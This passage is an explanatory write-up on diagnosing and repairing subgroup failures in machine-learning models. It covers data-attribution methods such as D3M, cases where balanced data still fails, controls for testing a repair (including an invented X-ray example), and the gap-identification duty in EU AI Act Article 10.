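4. Remove every training example whose combined score is negative, and train again.

If τᵢ(g) is the average score of training example i for subgroup g, and ℓ(g) is the model's average loss on that subgroup, the combined score is

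Aᵢ = Σ_g e^ℓ(g) · τᵢ(g) / Σ_g e^ℓ(g).

Suppose two subgroups have losses of 0.1 and 1.5, which gives them weights of about 0.2 and 0.8. A training example that scores +3 for the first and −1 for the second gets a weighted score of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so D3M removes it. With equal weights, it would score +1 and D3M would keep it.

D3M needs subgroup labels only for the validation data. A variant called Auto-D3M needs no subgroup labels. For each class, it finds the main way validation cases differ in which training examples they depend on, and splits the cases into two groups by that difference. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of both versions with that of ordinary training and of balancing by subgroup.

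| Task | Ordinary training | Subsampling | Reweighting | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in celebrity portraits | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Blond hair in celebrity portraits | 45.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

D3M equalled or beat both kinds of balancing on every task, even though balancing used subgroup labels for all the training data. Last-layer retraining did slightly better than D3M on Waterbirds, at 89.0%. Jain and colleagues point out that it had an advantage because it trains on the validation set, which has 133 images from the worst group, compared with 56 in the training set. Some of its success there may therefore come from new data instead of rebalancing.

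Auto-D3M's results are impressive for a method without labels, but on MultiNLI the researchers already knew that negation was the shortcut when they inspected the candidate directions and picked the one that captured it.

The size of a before-and-after gain can also depend as much on the original model as on the repair. Ordinary training reached 57.9% on Waterbirds here and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, so D3M's 87.2% is a gain of 29 points over one baseline and less than 2 over the other. The second baseline used a larger network and more extensive tuning, so the comparison isn't a fair test of D3M.

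Jain and colleagues also tried their methods on ImageNet, which has no recorded subgroups. They looked at the most extreme images along the direction that Auto-D3M found for each of seven classes, and could usually see a pattern. Photos of tench, a kind of fish, differed in whether a person was present. The researchers then sorted the validation images by hand for D3M, or let Auto-D3M split them. These are the worst-group accuracies for four of the classes:

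| Class and what divided its photos | Ordinary training | D3M, sorted by hand | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf: colour of coat | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Tench: person present or not | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Cauliflower: cooked or not | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Strawberry: on a plate or not | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% |

Accuracy over all of ImageNet fell by less than 0.3 points. Each class has only 50 test images, so one image can shift a subgroup's accuracy by several points, but all eight changes were in the right direction.

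### What D3M's success says about the cause

The age task is the most informative about diagnosis. Its training set had 40,000 portraits of young women and old men and 10,000 of old women and young men. D3M repaired much of the model's failure on the smaller groups without adding any portraits of them, although a developer who saw that failure would probably have blamed a shortage of such portraits.

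Removing portraits from the larger groups raises the smaller groups' share, so D3M's gains could come from balancing alone. Jain and colleagues also removed the same numbers of portraits at random, either from the whole dataset or from the larger groups only. D3M raised worst-group accuracy more efficiently than both. It needed to remove only about 10,000 portraits, while full balancing removed 30,000. The gains therefore depended on which portraits were removed, as well as on the groups' resulting shares.

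The portraits with the most harmful scores included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows or a 5 o'clock shadow. Many portraits in these categories were mislabelled, though Jain and colleagues' only example concerns hair colour, not age. Leaving out the five most harmful categories raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%.

This is strong evidence that particular training examples contributed to the failure. It doesn't rule out a gap in the training data, because adding portraits of old women might also have reduced the errors, but nobody tested that. D3M can succeed whether the harm comes from wrong labels, examples that strengthen a shortcut, or the sheer number of examples.

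### When balanced data leave the failure in place

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied the opposite problem, in which the developer balances the data correctly and the model still fails. Their form of balancing gives a case with label y and attribute z the weight

P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z).

Each example's weight is how common its combination of label and attribute would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. After weighting, the attribute on its own no longer predicts the label.

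The researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was high or low, and added coloured noise to the top of each image. In the first two rows of the table, balancing worked as intended. For the other two, they changed how they generated the images. All the tests used images without the misleading links.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
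| Balanced by colour and label | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, but the position of a green cross also predicts the label | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but the colour depends on both the label and the attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The third row describes a second shortcut that the developer did not balance. Chest drains could have the same effect in X-rays balanced by sex and pneumothorax.

In the fourth row, the noise has one colour if the label and the attribute are both 0, and another colour otherwise. Suppose balancing makes the label and the attribute independent, with each equal to 1 in half of the images. The first colour appears only with label 0, and two-thirds of the images with the second colour have label 1. The colour therefore still helps predict the label, although the balanced attribute no longer does.

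Balancing can also introduce new links in the data. In a task about whether readers found a product review helpful, the label depends on the text, so selecting reviews by both label and attribute (joint balancing) links the attribute to the useful content of the text. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy to 39.9%, from 9.2% with label balancing alone, but each model's accuracy on data like its own training data was 57.4% with joint balancing and 65.8% without it.

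Balancing partly worked on real portraits. For detecting blond hair, balancing by gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still below the overall accuracy of 83.9% on the same test. Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy only to 72.6%. Schrouff and colleagues then trained on the unbalanced data with a penalty that discouraged predictions from depending on gender among people with the same hair colour. Worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. They interpret this as a sign of a second misleading attribute, but the diagnosis is tentative because they found no strong candidate among the recorded attributes.

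A failed rebalancing is therefore weak evidence against a gap, since the data might lack cases of some other kind.

### Controls for a repair

A developer can test the main alternative explanations for a successful repair with six controls:

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Add or remove the same number of randomly chosen cases | Any change of that size would have helped as much |
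| Raise the subgroup's share while keeping the total fixed | The gain came from having more data |
| Train several times on both the old and the new data | One of the runs was unusually good or bad |
| Test on fresh cases, chosen without looking at the model's errors | The original errors were partly bad luck |
| Try several amounts of added data, to get a dose-response curve | One particular batch happened to help |
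| Report accuracy on every subgroup | The difference shrank because other subgroups got worse |

Adding randomly chosen data is the control that most directly tests the diagnosis. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* included a version of this control, adding 1,000 more patients from the same hospital as the test patients. This generally improved accuracy, both overall and for subgroups. An improvement after adding patients from a carefully chosen hospital therefore doesn't by itself show that the choice mattered.

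Repeated runs are necessary because results can vary widely between runs. On the portraits, Just Train Twice had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across Idrissi and colleagues' five runs, so two runs on identical data would typically differ by around 10 points.

Fresh test cases also guard against a subtler mistake, which is crediting a fix for failures that would have disappeared with any retraining. Suppose each of 1,000 test cases has a 90% chance of a right answer in any training run, independently of the others, and one run gets 100 of them wrong. Retraining on exactly the same data would correct about 90 of those, so a developer who rechecks only those 100 cases could conclude that a useless change fixed 90% of the failures. Errors in real models recur more than this, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always makes the fix look better than it is. Bissoto and colleagues sensibly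 used only the automatically discovered group for training and tuning, and kept the pacemaker labels for the final test.

A dose-response curve is harder to produce by luck than a single improvement. If a subgroup has too few training cases, its error should fall along a learning curve as the developer adds more. An error that drops sharply at one batch and then stays flat suggests something about that batch was responsible.

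The last control checks whether the fix reduced accuracy on other subgroups. Making other subgroups worse doesn't raise worst-group accuracy, but that metric doesn't show how much accuracy they lose when the worst group improves. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. That average weights each group by its share of the training data, and the two largest groups made up about 95% of that data, so they must have lost accuracy. Whether the improvement justifies the loss depends on how much harm the errors do.

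Overall accuracy can barely change even when a fix helps one group and harms another. In a second dataset in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, adding emergency patients to the training data of a model for urgent admissions raised accuracy by 1.6 points for white patients and lowered it by 4.2 for Black patients, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1. Only 17 of the urgent patients were Black, so the drop for Black patients may be due to chance.

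### A repair that fails against random data

In this invented example, a hospital's X-ray classifier has 10,000 training images, 5% of them from portable scanners. It is only 70% accurate on portable images, and the developer suspects that it had too few of them to learn from. After the developer adds 1,000 portable images and retrains, accuracy rises to 76% on fresh portable images and does not fall on other images. By a before-and-after test, the repair worked and the diagnosis was right.

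The developer then runs the controls, training five times on each dataset:

| Training data | Accuracy, portable images | Accuracy, other images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one run | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Original 10,000 images | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| 1,000 portable images added | 76.0% | 88.6% |
| 1,000 random images from other scanners added | 75.6% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 portable images in place of 1,000 others | 72.3% | 87.5% |

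Of the 6-point gain, 2 points come from an unlucky original run and 3.6 from adding images of any kind, which leaves only 0.4 for the portable images in particular. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a difference between two averages of five runs is √(2 × 1.5²/5), or about 0.95, so the true effect of the portable images could easily be zero. Similarly, when the total number of images was fixed, replacing other images with portable ones raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

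A developer who skipped the controls might spend years collecting portable images when any other images would have helped about as much, and might never investigate why accuracy on portable images remained about 13 points lower.

### The duty to identify gaps under EU law

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to identify gaps or shortcomings in their training and test data that prevent compliance with the Act, and to work out how to address them. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 10 does not prescribe a retraining test, so providers will have some freedom to decide what evidence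 of a gap is good enough.
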